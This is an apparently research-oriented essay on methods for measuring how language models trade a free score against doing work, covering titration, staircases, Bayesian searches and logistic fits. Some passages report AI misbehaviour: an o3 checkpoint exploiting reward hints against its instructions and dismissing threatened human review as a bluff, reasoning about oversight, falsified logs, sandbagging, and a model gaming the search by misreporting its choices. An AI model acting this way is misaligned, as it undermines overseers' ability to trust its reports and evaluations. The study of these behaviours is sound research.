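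Two of the scoring rules in Wu and colleagues' experiment happen to correspond to these end points. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost nothing, refusing for zero was equivalent to taking f = 0. The models still refused some questions, although they were prompted to score as high as possible and a blind guess had a one in four chance of being right. When right answers earned nothing and wrong ones lost a point, refusing was like taking f = S, since it matched the best available result. Even so, the models answered 58% to 94% of the questions.

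Models seem to make far fewer such errors when both options are just numbers. In 1,260 comparisons across seven open models, Buchanan and Foster found that the models always chose the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk. An end-point failure in a free-score experiment is therefore more likely to be related to the task than to comparing the scores.

An informal experiment posted on an online forum gave several chatbots 20 extremely hard mathematics puzzles, with one point for each right answer, nothing for a wrong one and the goal of maximising the score. The chatbots attempted every puzzle when they had no way to skip. When they were offered 10 "lifelines", each of which let them skip a puzzle for zero points, most used a small number, perhaps two or three. These were tuned models, which had learned to predict text and then been trained to follow instructions and give answers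 that people rate highly. A base version of Llama without this further training used no lifelines, and neither did Monday, a chatbot with a contrarian manner. The author saw the same pattern in more than 40 runs but gave no exact counts for each model, and tested only one base model.

The author thinks training gave the tuned models something like discomfort at being wrong, but the result has other possible explanations. The puzzles were so hard that skipping them may have barely lowered a model's expected score. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each puzzle, using three lifelines would lower its expected score by only 0.03 points, and even a slight tendency to avoid work could outweigh that. Barkan and colleagues mention that developers also sometimes train models to decline questions when uncertain, to reduce false answers. That habit could carry over to a test in which declining has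 no benefit.

The models may also have assumed that wrong answers carried a hidden penalty, since lifelines would otherwise be pointless. The author rejected this explanation, partly because the base model used no lifelines. But the base model may have ignored them, which would look the same as choosing rationally. The author also argued that a fixed penalty should always produce the same number of skips, whereas the number changed with how many lifelines were on offer. That is a reasonable objection to a fixed penalty, but the models may also have skipped different numbers of questions because they took the offer as a suggestion to use some of the lifelines.

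The wording of a request appears to affect how often models decline, even when no points are involved. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, some involving physically impossible designs. Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams when it had to give a full answer. On a later set of designs, it rejected every impossible one when asked only whether each design was feasible. Rewording the rule for when to decline also raised rejections on the original beams, though not consistently on the later designs.

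The forum experiment changed the wording and the available choices together, because only the prompts with lifelines mentioned skipping. A better version would mention skipping in every prompt, state that wrong answers carry no penalty, and vary only the points for a skip. It would also use puzzles that the model solves perhaps half the time, so that skipping for zero points would mean giving up a good chance of scoring.

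### Making the free score uncertain

The experimenter can vary the certainty of the free score as well as its size. A free score of f points given with probability q has an expected value of qf, so a score-maximiser takes it when qf is greater than pS. For 40 numbers, where pS is 80, a free 100 points is worth taking when its probability is above 80%, and a free 90 points when its probability is above 89%.

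Setting f equal to S and varying only q is particularly useful because both options then give either 100 points or nothing, and differ only in their odds and the work. A dislike of risk no longer favours the free option, as it would if the free score were certain. For the invented model, the 40 conversions are worth 65 certain points, and so, on its curve, is a 73% chance of 100 points. It should therefore switch at q = 73%, 7 percentage points below its 80% chance of succeeding at the task. This gap reflects the work, so there is no need to subtract the result of a separate lottery. It measures the same aversion as the 9-point reduction found with a certain free score, but in percentage points of probability instead of points of score.

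For this to work, the model has to believe the stated probability. An experiment with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, suggests that it may not.

### Reward hints in the o3 experiment

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test in which a hint about what earns a reward conflicts with a direct instruction. The model had to output a number, and the hint indicated that an odd number would be rewarded. The researchers measured the gaming rate, or how often the model followed the hint, for three versions of o3. Two were checkpoints saved early and late in reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. The third was the version OpenAI released.

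The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two across several paraphrases of the instructions, although the wording also had a large effect on the rates.

The researchers then renamed the field that contained the hint. The model also exploited the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", and did so more as training went on, but it did not when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". This is fairly good evidence that the model was responding to the idea of reward, because a model that followed any conspicuous hint would have followed this one whatever the field was called.

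The late checkpoint also exploited the hint when the researchers encoded it in a programming language known for being extremely difficult to follow. The model worked out the meaning by reasoning alone. In some runs, it followed the hint even after the prompt had said, in increasingly emphatic terms, that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted.

Another variation stated what percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The gaming rate changed somewhat with this figure, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. The researchers also told the model that a person would read its reasoning if it violated the instructions. The late checkpoint sometimes concluded that this was a bluff, reasoning that the dataset was too large for anyone to review. The researchers warn against assuming that the model acts as if a stated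 consequence were true. The model might similarly doubt a stated 80% chance of a free score, and the switching point would then partly measure how much it trusts the prompt.

The production model's lower gaming rate could mean that safety training removed its interest in reward or taught it to hide that interest. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, compares how often the late checkpoint and the production model reasoned about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. In a test where the model could falsify a log, this reasoning fell from 54.9% of the late checkpoint's samples to 2.7% of the production model's, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, and in a test of deliberate underperformance it rose from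 23.5% to 54.5%. Where the reasoning mostly disappeared, the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking this way or had stopped writing it down.

In the discussion below the toy experiment, one commenter argues that a model with long-term plans would not have exploited the hint so openly, which suggests that the late checkpoint was interested in immediate reward. The researcher replies that it is impossible to tell. The model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the hint was what the developers really wanted. It had also not yet been trained in any way that would give it a reason to look well behaved.

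Following the hint breaks an instruction, so the gaming rate reflects both how much the model responds to reward and how readily it disobeys. Taking a permitted free score breaks no rule, so an obedient model might ignore every hint and still take a free score as soon as it exceeded pS. The hint also has no stated number of points that an experimenter could vary to find a switching point. One number is no more work to output than another, so effort differs only with the encoded hint, where the model does extra work to learn what will be rewarded. A free score instead lets the model earn points by doing less.

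## Procedures for finding the switching point

After choosing the task and its score, the experimenter has to decide which free scores to offer and in what order. Psychologists have long faced the same problem, for instance when they look for the loudness at which a listener hears a tone half the time. A model near its switching point is similarly inconsistent, and sometimes takes the free score and sometimes does the task.

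### Methods from the study of the senses

*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) compares the main procedures. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses a set of levels in advance, tests each one many times in random order and fits a curve to the results. For a free score, the levels might be every 10 points from 0 to 120. According to *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022), the method's main advantage is that the wide spread of levels shows the whole curve. But many trials fall far from the switching point, and the experimenter may need a pilot study to find a sensible range.

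The method of limits is quicker. The experimenter starts with an offer that the model will almost certainly take and lowers it in equal steps until the model refuses. If the model takes 100, 90, 80 and 70 points and refuses 60, the estimate is 65, halfway between the last two offers. But one stray refusal at 90 would end the search with an estimate of 95. Starting higher or using smaller steps gives the model more chances to make such a mistake, so the estimate depends partly on those choices.

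An up-down staircase continues after the first refusal. The experimenter lowers the offer after each acceptance and raises it after each refusal. Starting at 50 with steps of 10, a chooser with a threshold of 65 refuses 50 and 60, takes 70, refuses 60, takes 70, and so on. Levitt recommends waiting for at least six or eight changes of direction and then averaging the peaks and valleys, which here gives 65. If the chooser takes 50 points by mistake, the offer drops to 40 and then climbs back, which adds two trials. The experimenter can also start with large steps and shrink them. It is safer to start with steps that are too large than too small, because a first step of twice the best size loses about a quarter of the method's efficiency, while one of half the best size loses nearly all of it.

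The staircase requires only that higher offers make acceptance more likely. Even this could fail for a language model, which might accept 90 free points in place of a task worth 100 but refuse 120 as suspicious. A staircase that reached 120 would then keep raising the offer, whereas testing a fixed set of offers would show the drop in acceptance.

### From waiting to working

Titration means changing an offer step by step to find an indifference point. The psychologist James Mazur used it in the 1980s to study how delay reduces the value of food to pigeons. Steele-Feldman and Anderson (2013) describe the usual design in *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments*. The pigeon chooses between a standard option, which never changes, and an adjusting option. Because the pigeon can't be told what the options are, each block begins with forced trials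 that expose it to both. It then makes two free choices. The experimenter makes the adjusting option worse if the pigeon picks it both times, and better if the pigeon picks the standard option both times. In the adjusting-amount version, the experimenter changes the size of the reward. For a language model, the free score would be the adjusting amount and the task would be the standard option.

The experimenter can also adjust the work. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment in which Mazur let pigeons choose between making 5 pecks after 6 seconds and making more pecks after 20 seconds. The birds accepted up to 30 pecks to put the work off. With the invented model, the experimenter could fix the free score at 65 points and lengthen the list until the model was indifferent, which would happen at 40 numbers. However, a longer list also lowers the chance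 of success, so keeping the task constant and adjusting the free score is usually clearer.

A progressive-ratio test offers no alternative reward. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* that an animal must respond more times for each successive reward, for example 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times. The point at which it quits, called the break point, serves as a measure of its motivation. *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation* cautions that the break point can also reflect changes unrelated to motivation, and that different schedules may not be comparable. A language model might likewise stop because it has run out of steps or started to fail.

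Mao and colleagues adapted the idea of increasing difficulty to artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent could pick fruit for another that couldn't reach it, and the experimenters made helping harder by widening a desert between two patches of fruit. Agents whose training reward included the other agent's welfare were less sensitive to this difficulty than more self-interested agents. The researchers recommend also testing a morally neutral behaviour, because an agent that ignores all difficulty would look committed to anything it did.

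### Pricing mental effort in people

The closest human counterpart to the free-score experiment comes from *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013), which developed a task to put a price on mental effort. Participants watched a series of letters and indicated whether each one matched the letter N places earlier, which gets harder as N rises. After practising every level, they chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the easiest level (N = 1) for a smaller amount, which started at $1.

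The smaller amount went up when a participant chose the harder level and down when the participant chose the easier one, and each adjustment was half the last. After six choices, the researchers took the resulting amount as the indifference point. They mixed the choices for different levels in random order and labelled the levels by colour rather than number, so that the numbers would not influence anyone. They then picked one choice at random, and the participant had to carry it out for pay.

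The $2 was worth less at harder levels. For the 4-back, it was worth $0.98 on average to the 25 younger adults and $0.40 to the 25 older ones. The younger adults would give up an average of $1.02 to do the easiest level instead. Participants were paid for keeping up their effort, not for accuracy, so a dislike of risk should have had little influence. The effect of difficulty also remained after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and speed.

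A second experiment varied the payment. On average, a $5 payment for the 3-back was worth $3.07 and a $1 payment was worth $0.60, so the effort reduced the payment's value by $1.93 and $0.40 respectively. If models behave similarly, a gap of 15 points on a 100-point task would not imply a gap of 15 points on a 1,000-point task. An experimenter should therefore compare levels of effort at the same task score, or repeat the search at several scores.

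The procedure could not detect a preference for effort because it did not let people choose a harder level for less money, which some might have done out of boredom with the easiest level. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, found that the prospect of stair-climbing lowered the value of a reward for some people and raised it for others. Offers of free scores should therefore extend above the task score. Otherwise, the invented task-valuer, which switches at 105 points for the shortest list, would appear to have no switching point.

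### A halving search and its weakness

The same halving rule works for free scores. Suppose a chooser has a threshold of 65 points and the search starts at 50, halfway between 0 and 100. The table shows the first five rounded offers when the chooser makes no mistakes, and what happens if it takes the first offer by mistake.

| Offer | No mistakes | First offer taken by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, refused | 50, taken |
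| 2 | 75, taken | 25, refused |
| 3 | 62.5, refused | 37.5, refused |
| 4 | 68.75, taken | 43.75, refused |
| 5 | 65.6, taken | 46.9, refused |

Without mistakes, five offers narrow the switching point to between 62.5 and 65.6. If the chooser mistakenly accepts the first offer, of 50, the search can never return above 50, because the second offer is 25 points lower and the remaining steps of 12.5, 6.25, 3.125 and so on add up to only 25. Even if the chooser answers every later offer correctly, the search settles on a figure about 15 points too low. The mistake can't be detected from the answers, since a chooser with a threshold of 49 would have given the same ones.

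Such mistakes may be common. A noisier chooser might also have a switching point of 65 but take 50 points 18% of the time and 75 points 73% of the time. Its first two answers would both be correct in only 60% of searches, and the other 40% would end below 50 or above 75. Making each offer five times and following the majority would reduce that 40% to about 16%, but would require five times as many trials.

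### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian search avoids this problem by never ruling out any possibility completely. *QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) presents a general method of this kind. The experimenter lists possible choice curves, with different switching points and slopes, and gives each a starting probability. Before each trial, the program calculates which offer should most reduce uncertainty about the curve, on average over the possible answers. It makes that offer and uses the answer to update the probability of every curve.

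Suppose the only candidates for the switching point are 40, 65 and 90, all equally likely, and that the model makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If it takes a free score of 50, the probability of 40 rises to 90% and the other two fall to about 5% each. If it then refuses 50 on the next trial, the two choices cancel out and all three candidates are equally likely again. The mistake has used up two trials, but the search can continue.

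In tests of visual judgment with 72 adults, Paire and colleagues found that QUEST+, constant stimuli and a staircase gave equivalent estimates of the point at which two stimuli seem equal. But with 64 trials, QUEST+ overestimated people's sensitivity to small differences. This suggests that in a free-score experiment, a short search will estimate the switching point more reliably than the slope, β.

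QUEST+ is also less suited to measuring how often a chooser answers at random. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared adaptive methods on simulated observers and found that QUEST+ estimated guess and lapse rates relatively poorly, because it chose trials mainly to estimate the threshold and slope. Methods that targeted guess and lapse rates did better, and the paper's own method did so by choosing very easy trials at the extremes. An experimenter using QUEST+ should therefore add some offers of 0 points and of the full task score, whether or not the program selects them.

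### Bias in titration

Even a staircase that recovers from mistakes can settle in the wrong place. Steele-Feldman and Anderson proved this for a simple learner that values each option by the last reward that option gave and chooses with some randomness. The learner has no inherent preference for either option, and its choice depends only on the difference between the two values. The experimenter moves the offer in equal steps and takes the average of the late offers as the indifference point.

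The offer then performs a random walk. Its next move depends only on its present level, so the long-run average is

average offer = Σ fᵢYᵢ / Σ Yᵢ, where Y₀ = 1 and Yᵢ = (u₀/d₁) × (u₁/d₂) × … × (uᵢ₋₁/dᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the offer at level i, uᵢ and dᵢ are the probabilities of moving up and down from that level, and Yᵢ is the relative amount of time the offer spends there.

Suppose each extra point is worth a little less than the one before, as on the invented model's curve of x^0.74. If the task is worth 65 certain points, the difference in value between 45 and 65 points is larger than the difference between 65 and 85. The model is therefore more likely to refuse 45 than to take 85, so the offer rises from low levels faster than it falls from high ones, and its average is above 65. Offers also cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, which is a second source of bias. If every point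 is worth the same, only this second bias remains.

For the invented model, both effects are small. If the steps are 10 points and the model is random enough to refuse 45 points 83% of the time and take 85 points 81% of the time, the formula gives an average about a quarter of a point too high. For a much noisier model, where those rates are 63% and 62%, the error is about 0.8 points. Both errors are much smaller than the uncertainty of about 8 points from measuring the success rate with 100 runs.

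Animal experiments have found larger errors. When the two options were identical, so that the correct indifference point was known, the measured point was about 15% too high in one of Mazur's experiments and about 33% too high in one with starlings. Two other experiments found a bias in the opposite direction in nearly every animal, which the proof does not explain. The size of the bias is therefore hard to predict for a new kind of subject. Setting steps as a percentage of the current offer can also make the offers drift downwards, since a 10% cut followed by a 10% rise takes 100 points to 90 and then to 99.

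The proof covers only a learner that bases its choices on the latest reward. Steele-Feldman and Anderson simulated learners with longer memories and found that the bias usually grew. These learners react to an average of old offers, so the current offer can move further before their choices change.

### Fresh and shared contexts

Unlike with human or animal subjects, an experimenter can erase a language model's memory of earlier offers by starting a new conversation for each trial. The model's parameters don't change between trials, and the prompt contains only the current offer. Each choice is then independent of the others, as long as the developer doesn't update the model during the experiment.

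The bias in the proof remains even with fresh contexts, however. A model that reads the current offer in its prompt acts much like a learner that relies on the latest reward, so its random choices can still push the average offer too high. To correct this, the experimenter should fit a curve to the share of acceptances at each offer instead of averaging the offers. The experimenter can then test the estimate, say 65 points, by offering it in 100 new conversations and checking whether the model accepts about half the time. Steele-Feldman and Anderson proposed a similar check for animals and knew of no experiment that had done it.

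When a staircase runs inside one conversation, the earlier offers stay in the model's context, and the model can adapt to them without any change to its parameters, as the fruit-picking agents did through their memory. An offer of 65 points may look generous after one of 40 but low after one of 90. The model may also repeat its previous choice to appear consistent. In similar tasks with people, *Side Effects in Time Discounting Procedures* treats the option that stays fixed as the reference point for judging the other, but a model in a fresh context can't tell which option is fixed.

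The model might also work out the rule that sets the offers and adjust its answers, as Levitt warns people can do with a staircase. With a halving search, this can earn it more points. Suppose a model values the task at 65 points and has refused 50. If it honestly takes 75, the next offer is 62.5, which it refuses. If it refuses 75 instead, it loses 10 points on that trial, but the next offer is 87.5, which is worth 22.5 points more to it than the task. It gains 12.5 points over the two trials, and the experimenter concludes that its switching point is above 75. Carrying out one choice at random, as Westbrook and colleagues did, makes each choice count but doesn't remove this incentive.

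Sometimes the experimenter wants trials to share a context, for instance to study how an agent chooses after hours of work. Levitt suggests mixing trials from two or more staircases at random, so that the subject can't predict the next offer. The experimenter can also test for memory by running two identical staircases, taking the next trial from the first after the model accepts an offer and from the second after it refuses one. If the two give clearly different switching points, the model's last choice is influencing its next one.

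### Choosing a procedure

For short tasks, a fixed grid of offers in fresh contexts is usually better. The experimenter can run all the trials at once, and a mistaken answer affects only the count at one offer. The grid also shows whether the curve is flat, dips at high offers or fails to reach 0 and 1 at the ends. Randomising the trial order prevents an unannounced model update from affecting only the high offers.

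A grid needs more trials than a search. For the noisy chooser in the halving example, an offer of 30 points gives only about a ninth as much information about the switching point as an offer of 65. To estimate that point with a standard error of 2.5 points, an ideal search that made every offer at exactly 65 would need 64 trials, while a grid from 0 to 120 in steps of 10 would need about 210. A real search would need more than 64 because it has to find the right region first, so it would save fewer than 150 trials. When the prompts are short, that saving is rarely worth the added complications of a search.

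The saving matters more when each refusal starts a long agent run. If a run costs $20 and the model refuses about half the offers, the grid would cost about $2,100 and the ideal search $640. The experimenter could then use a Bayesian search, still with a fresh context for every trial, and reserve some runs for offers at both ends of the range. When many runs can go in parallel but each takes hours, a compromise is to make a few widely spaced offers first and then place a narrow grid around the point where the model's choices change.

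## Fitting a curve and reading off the indifference point

The experimenter counts how often the model accepts each free score in the grid. Fitting a curve to all the choices gives an estimate of the indifference point, where the model accepts half the time, and a margin of error. Drawing a line between the acceptance rates just below and just above one half would give a rough estimate, but it would ignore the other rates and give no margin of error.

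### The logistic choice curve

The usual choice is the logistic curve,

log[P / (1 − P)] = β(f − m),

where P is the probability of taking the free score f, and m is the indifference point. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of taking the offer divided by the chance of working. When f equals m, the log-odds are zero and P is one half, whatever the value of β. Keeling and colleagues used the same 50% criterion when they traded points against described pain.

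The slope, β, shows how sharply the choices change around the indifference point. Each extra point offered multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^β. If β is 0.1, ten more points multiply the odds by about 2.7, and acceptance rises from 25% to 75% over a range of about 22 points. If β is 1, the same rise takes about 2 points. If β is 0, the curve is flat and the size of the offer doesn't affect acceptance.

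The logistic curve suits language models because they give every possible next token a number, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. If a model answers with one of two tokens, the log-odds are normally the difference between their logits. Fitting the curve therefore means assuming that this difference grows linearly with the free score.

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple visual tasks. They varied the contrast, size or shape of images and asked models to choose between two answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average logit difference rose almost linearly with the strength of the visual evidence. Points in a prompt might not have the same effect, so an experimenter should still compare the fitted curve with the raw counts.

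### A worked fit

Suppose the experimenter has tried a few widely spaced offers and found that the invented model's switching point for 40 numbers is between 35 and 95. The experimenter then makes five offers in that range, each in 40 fresh conversations.

| Free score (invented example) | Taken, out of 40 | Observed share | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 7 | 17.5% | 18% |
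| 65 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 33 | 82.5% | 82% |
| 95 | 38 | 95% | 95% |

For any values of m and β, the formula gives a probability for each of the 200 choices. A computer searches for the pair of values that makes the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Here those values are m = 65 and β = 0.10.

A calculation by hand comes close to the fitted curve. The observed log-odds are log(7/33) = −1.55 at 50 points and log(33/7) = 1.55 at 80 points, a rise of 3.1 over 30 points, or about 0.10 per point. At 65 points the model took exactly half of the offers, so the log-odds are zero.

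Because these offers are spread evenly around the switching point, its standard error has a simple form:

SE(m) = 1 / (β √Σ nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of trials at each offer and the sum runs over the five offers. The result is about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 points on either side, from 61 to 69. The 65-point offer contributes 10 of the 25.4 units in the sum, while the offers of 35 and 95 contribute fewer than 2 each. With 10 trials per offer instead of 40, the interval would be twice as wide.

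Including the 8-point uncertainty in the score-maximising threshold makes the 15-point gap uncertain by about 9 points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Doubling the number of offers would barely reduce this uncertainty, but measuring the success rate with 400 runs instead of 100 would cut it to between 5 and 6 points.

### Lapses

The simple curve assumes that acceptance approaches 0% for very low offers and 100% for very high ones. A model may instead refuse some large offers because it misreads the prompt or distrusts it. Researchers who study perception call such errors lapses, and add two terms for them:

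P = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · σ(β(f − m)),

where σ is the logistic function, γ is the acceptance rate for even the smallest offers, and λ is the refusal rate for even the largest.

Leaving these terms out can move the estimate. Suppose the invented model refuses 10% of offers regardless of size but otherwise follows the same curve. A fit without lapses would put the switching point at about 69 instead of 65 and the slope at 0.08 instead of 0.10. Even with the correct formula, the switching point could mean 65 points, where the model values the two options equally, or about 67, where it takes the offer half the time. If the refusals are accidental, 65 is the better measure of what the task is worth to the model. The experimenter should report which definition they used.

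*Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets the lapse rate vary between 0 and 10%, which reduces the bias from isolated slips. Errors on the easiest trials can also come from low sensitivity or a narrow range of trials, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however easy the trial became. It adds lapse terms only when they improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

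The five offers in the worked example are not enough to tell whether lapses occur, because the simple curve itself predicts 5% refusals at 95 points. At 120 points, it predicts fewer than 1%, so four refusals in 40 trials would be good evidence of lapses.

Lapses may also depend on the size of the incentives. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) simulates choosers facing increasing incentives. Their curves become steeper and their lapses rarer, while the threshold stays at about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter could look for the same pattern by multiplying the task score and every offer by ten.

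### Adding effort to the curve

The experimenter can fit the results for all three list lengths together by making the switching point depend on effort:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β(f − pS + kE),

where E is the number of tokens the task takes and k is the number of points the model gives up per token. In the invented example, k is 1/60, so the curve for 40 numbers crosses one half at 80 − 900/60 = 65 points.

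This version counts any dislike of risk as dislike of effort. Replacing pS with the switching points from the matched lottery corrects this. The formula also assumes that every token counts equally against the task and that the slope is the same at all lengths. Fitting each length separately first is safer, since a model may choose less consistently on long tasks. Another term can account for a preference for whichever option comes first in the prompt.

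### Flat, sharp and out-of-range curves

Software fits the log-odds as a straight line, a + βf, and calculates the switching point, m = −a/β, as the value of f where the line crosses zero. If β is close to zero, a tiny change in it can cause a large change in m.

Suppose a model ignores the free score and accepts 16 of 40 offers at each of five levels from 35 to 95. If it happens to accept one more at 95, the fitted switching point is about 340. If the extra acceptance is at 35 instead, the fitted switching point is about −210. One choice out of 200 shifts the estimate by about 550 points, and neither estimate is informative about the model.

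Similar figures appear in published results. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the severity of a consequence from 0 to 10. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fitted slope was 0.03 for human oversight and −0.01 for free time, and the formula gave switching points of 68.83 and −51.07. Neither slope differed significantly from zero. When the 95% interval for the slope includes zero, the corresponding interval for the switching point is unbounded, so reporting a number is not useful.

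A clear slope doesn't guarantee a usable switching point either. Of the 23 combinations of model and consequence with a significant slope, 8 had a switching point outside the range of 0 to 10. GPT-5's was 15.97 for restrictions on its capabilities, and GPT-4o's was −5.56 for shutdown. A negative severity is impossible, so GPT-4o's result means only that, on the fitted curve, it mostly passed up the highest-scoring option even at level 0. Such results are better reported as "above 10" or "below 0".

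Very consistent choices cause the opposite problem. If a model refuses all 40 offers of 50 points and takes all 40 offers of 65, any switching point between them fits perfectly, and the best-fitting slope is infinite. Statisticians call this perfect separation. Some programs stop with an error, while others print a steep slope and a precise-looking switching point. Claude Opus 4.1's choices separated perfectly in the deletion scenario, and the fitted switching point was 0.50. The choices show only that it switched somewhere between level 0, which meant no possibility of deletion, and level 1.

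A bootstrap doesn't solve this. It repeatedly resamples the observed choices, refits the curve, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. If the model refuses every offer of 50 and accepts every offer of 65, each resample contains the same jump, so the spread is zero even though the indifference point could be anywhere between the two. The experimenter should report the interval from 50 to 65 and test more offers inside it.

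If a model refuses every offer up to 120 points, its switching point can be reported only as "above 120", along with the number of acceptances and trials at 120 points. Zero acceptances in 40 trials is still consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 7%. An offer of 1,000 points could help distinguish a model that values the task highly from one that ignores or distrusts every free score.

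### Pricing a user's inconvenience

In the closest published case of the full procedure, *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all now superseded, to decide on a user's behalf whether to accept money for an inconvenience. The inconvenience was a longer wait for an appointment, a walk to a new location, a longer wait for a food delivery, or a painful but harmless electric shock. The models could answer only yes or no.

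For each price, the researchers tested 100 rewards between €0.10 and €1,000, each about 10% larger than the last. They made every offer five times and fitted a logistic curve to the 500 answers. The indifference point was the reward at which the curve gave a 50% chance of acceptance. They repeated the fit on 2,000 bootstrap samples and reported the mean and standard deviation of the indifference point.

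| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60-minute food delay | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | below €0.10 | above €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

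Most of the models switched abruptly from refusing to accepting, so the curves usually located the price well. Claude's price for the 60-minute wait had a standard deviation of €0.70, but GPT-4o's price for the shock had one of €30.30. These figures are for one wording of the prompt, and rewording it sometimes moved a price by far more than its standard deviation.

Average prices can be misleading when some prices fall outside the tested range, as Mixtral's did. It accepted even the smallest payments for the food delay and refused even the largest for the shock. The paper's table gives these prices as limits, but the averages treat them as exactly €0.10 and €1,000. Mixtral's average is therefore €252.72, nearly all of it from the €1,000 limit. If the researchers had tested rewards up to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused, its average would have been about €2,500. Its median price would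 still be €5.40.

The user bears the inconvenience and receives the money, while the model only answers, so these prices don't measure what a model would give up to avoid its own work. A high price may reflect the model's guess about what the user would want. The experiment is still useful for the free-score design because it shows how models' choices can depart from a smooth curve.

### Refusing free money and round numbers

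Every model in the study sometimes refused or undervalued money offered for no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the responses often described such an offer as suspicious. People also tend to distrust offers that seem too good.

Suspicion is a particular concern with free scores because they reward the model for doing nothing. A suspicious model would refuse some of them and appear to value the task more than it does. The experimenter can check for this by offering a choice between f points and zero points, with no task attached to either. A model that reliably takes 65 points over zero probably isn't suspicious of the offer, so its refusals in the main experiment are more likely to be about the task.

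Some models also turned down rewards of €10, €100 and €1,000 while accepting slightly smaller ones. The pattern was clearest for DeepSeek V3 with the appointment and for Llama 3.3 70B with the food delay. Cedro and colleagues don't explain it. Asking the models to reason before answering made both kinds of refusal less common but made the boundaries noisier.

A logistic curve either rises throughout or falls throughout, so it can't reproduce a sudden dip. A dip in the data instead makes the fitted curve flatter and shifts it to one side. Suppose the experimenter adds an offer of 100 points to the worked example and the invented model takes it only 10 times in 40. The fitted slope drops from 0.10 to 0.04, and the switching point rises from 65 to 76. The switching point is now 4 points below the score-maximising threshold instead of 15, even though the model's choices at the other five offers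 haven't changed.

Lapse terms don't properly account for a dip in acceptance at a single round number such as 100, because they describe refusals at every high offer. It is better to plot the raw counts, test nearby offers such as 97 and 103, and report the fit with and without the round number. If the model accepts 97 and 103 but refuses 100, the dip is probably a reaction to the number itself.

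### Token probabilities instead of repeated choices

For some models, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated choices. Suppose the invented model has an 18% probability of accepting an offer of 50 points. In 40 runs, it might accept anywhere from 2 to 12 times. If it answers with a single token, the experimenter could read the 18% from one run.

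Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, tested this approach by asking GPT-4o to choose Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. They kept the price of Huggies at 30 cents and varied that of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs at each price. The model often began with a phrase such as "I would choose", so they recorded the probabilities at the position of the first token that settled the choice, which they call the pivot token.

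The words before the pivot differ from run to run, and so do the probabilities at the pivot. Sun and Zhang prove that the average of these probabilities still equals the true share of choices. Given the words already written, the chance of choosing Pampers is its probability at the pivot divided by the total probability of the three options. Averaging this chance over all the ways the response might begin gives the overall chance of choosing Pampers. The proof requires the model to sample tokens in exact proportion to their probabilities.

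Using probabilities required far fewer runs than using choices. Estimating price sensitivity to within 10% of its true value took 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with choices. Getting within 5% took 16 and 383. With just one run per price, the average estimate was −0.468 from probabilities and −8.754 from choices, against a true value of −0.463. The estimate from choices is probably so far off because a few choices can easily separate perfectly by price, which makes the fitted slope extremely steep.

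Probabilities reduce sampling noise but don't correct oddities in the model's behaviour. For example, demand for Pampers rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents in both measures. Sun and Zhang suggest that round numbers may again be responsible.

The experimenter must also read the probabilities at the right position. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the most probable option at the first token with the answer the model then writes. For Llama2-7b-Chat, an older model, the two differed in 51.4% of cases. Including an example answer in the prompt could also shift the first-token probabilities sharply towards one letter, while the written answers stayed more evenly spread. Reading the probabilities at the pivot token, where the model makes its choice, avoids much of this problem.

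### Temperature and the slope

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. It divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities, so for a one-token answer the choice curve becomes

P = σ(β(f − m) / T),

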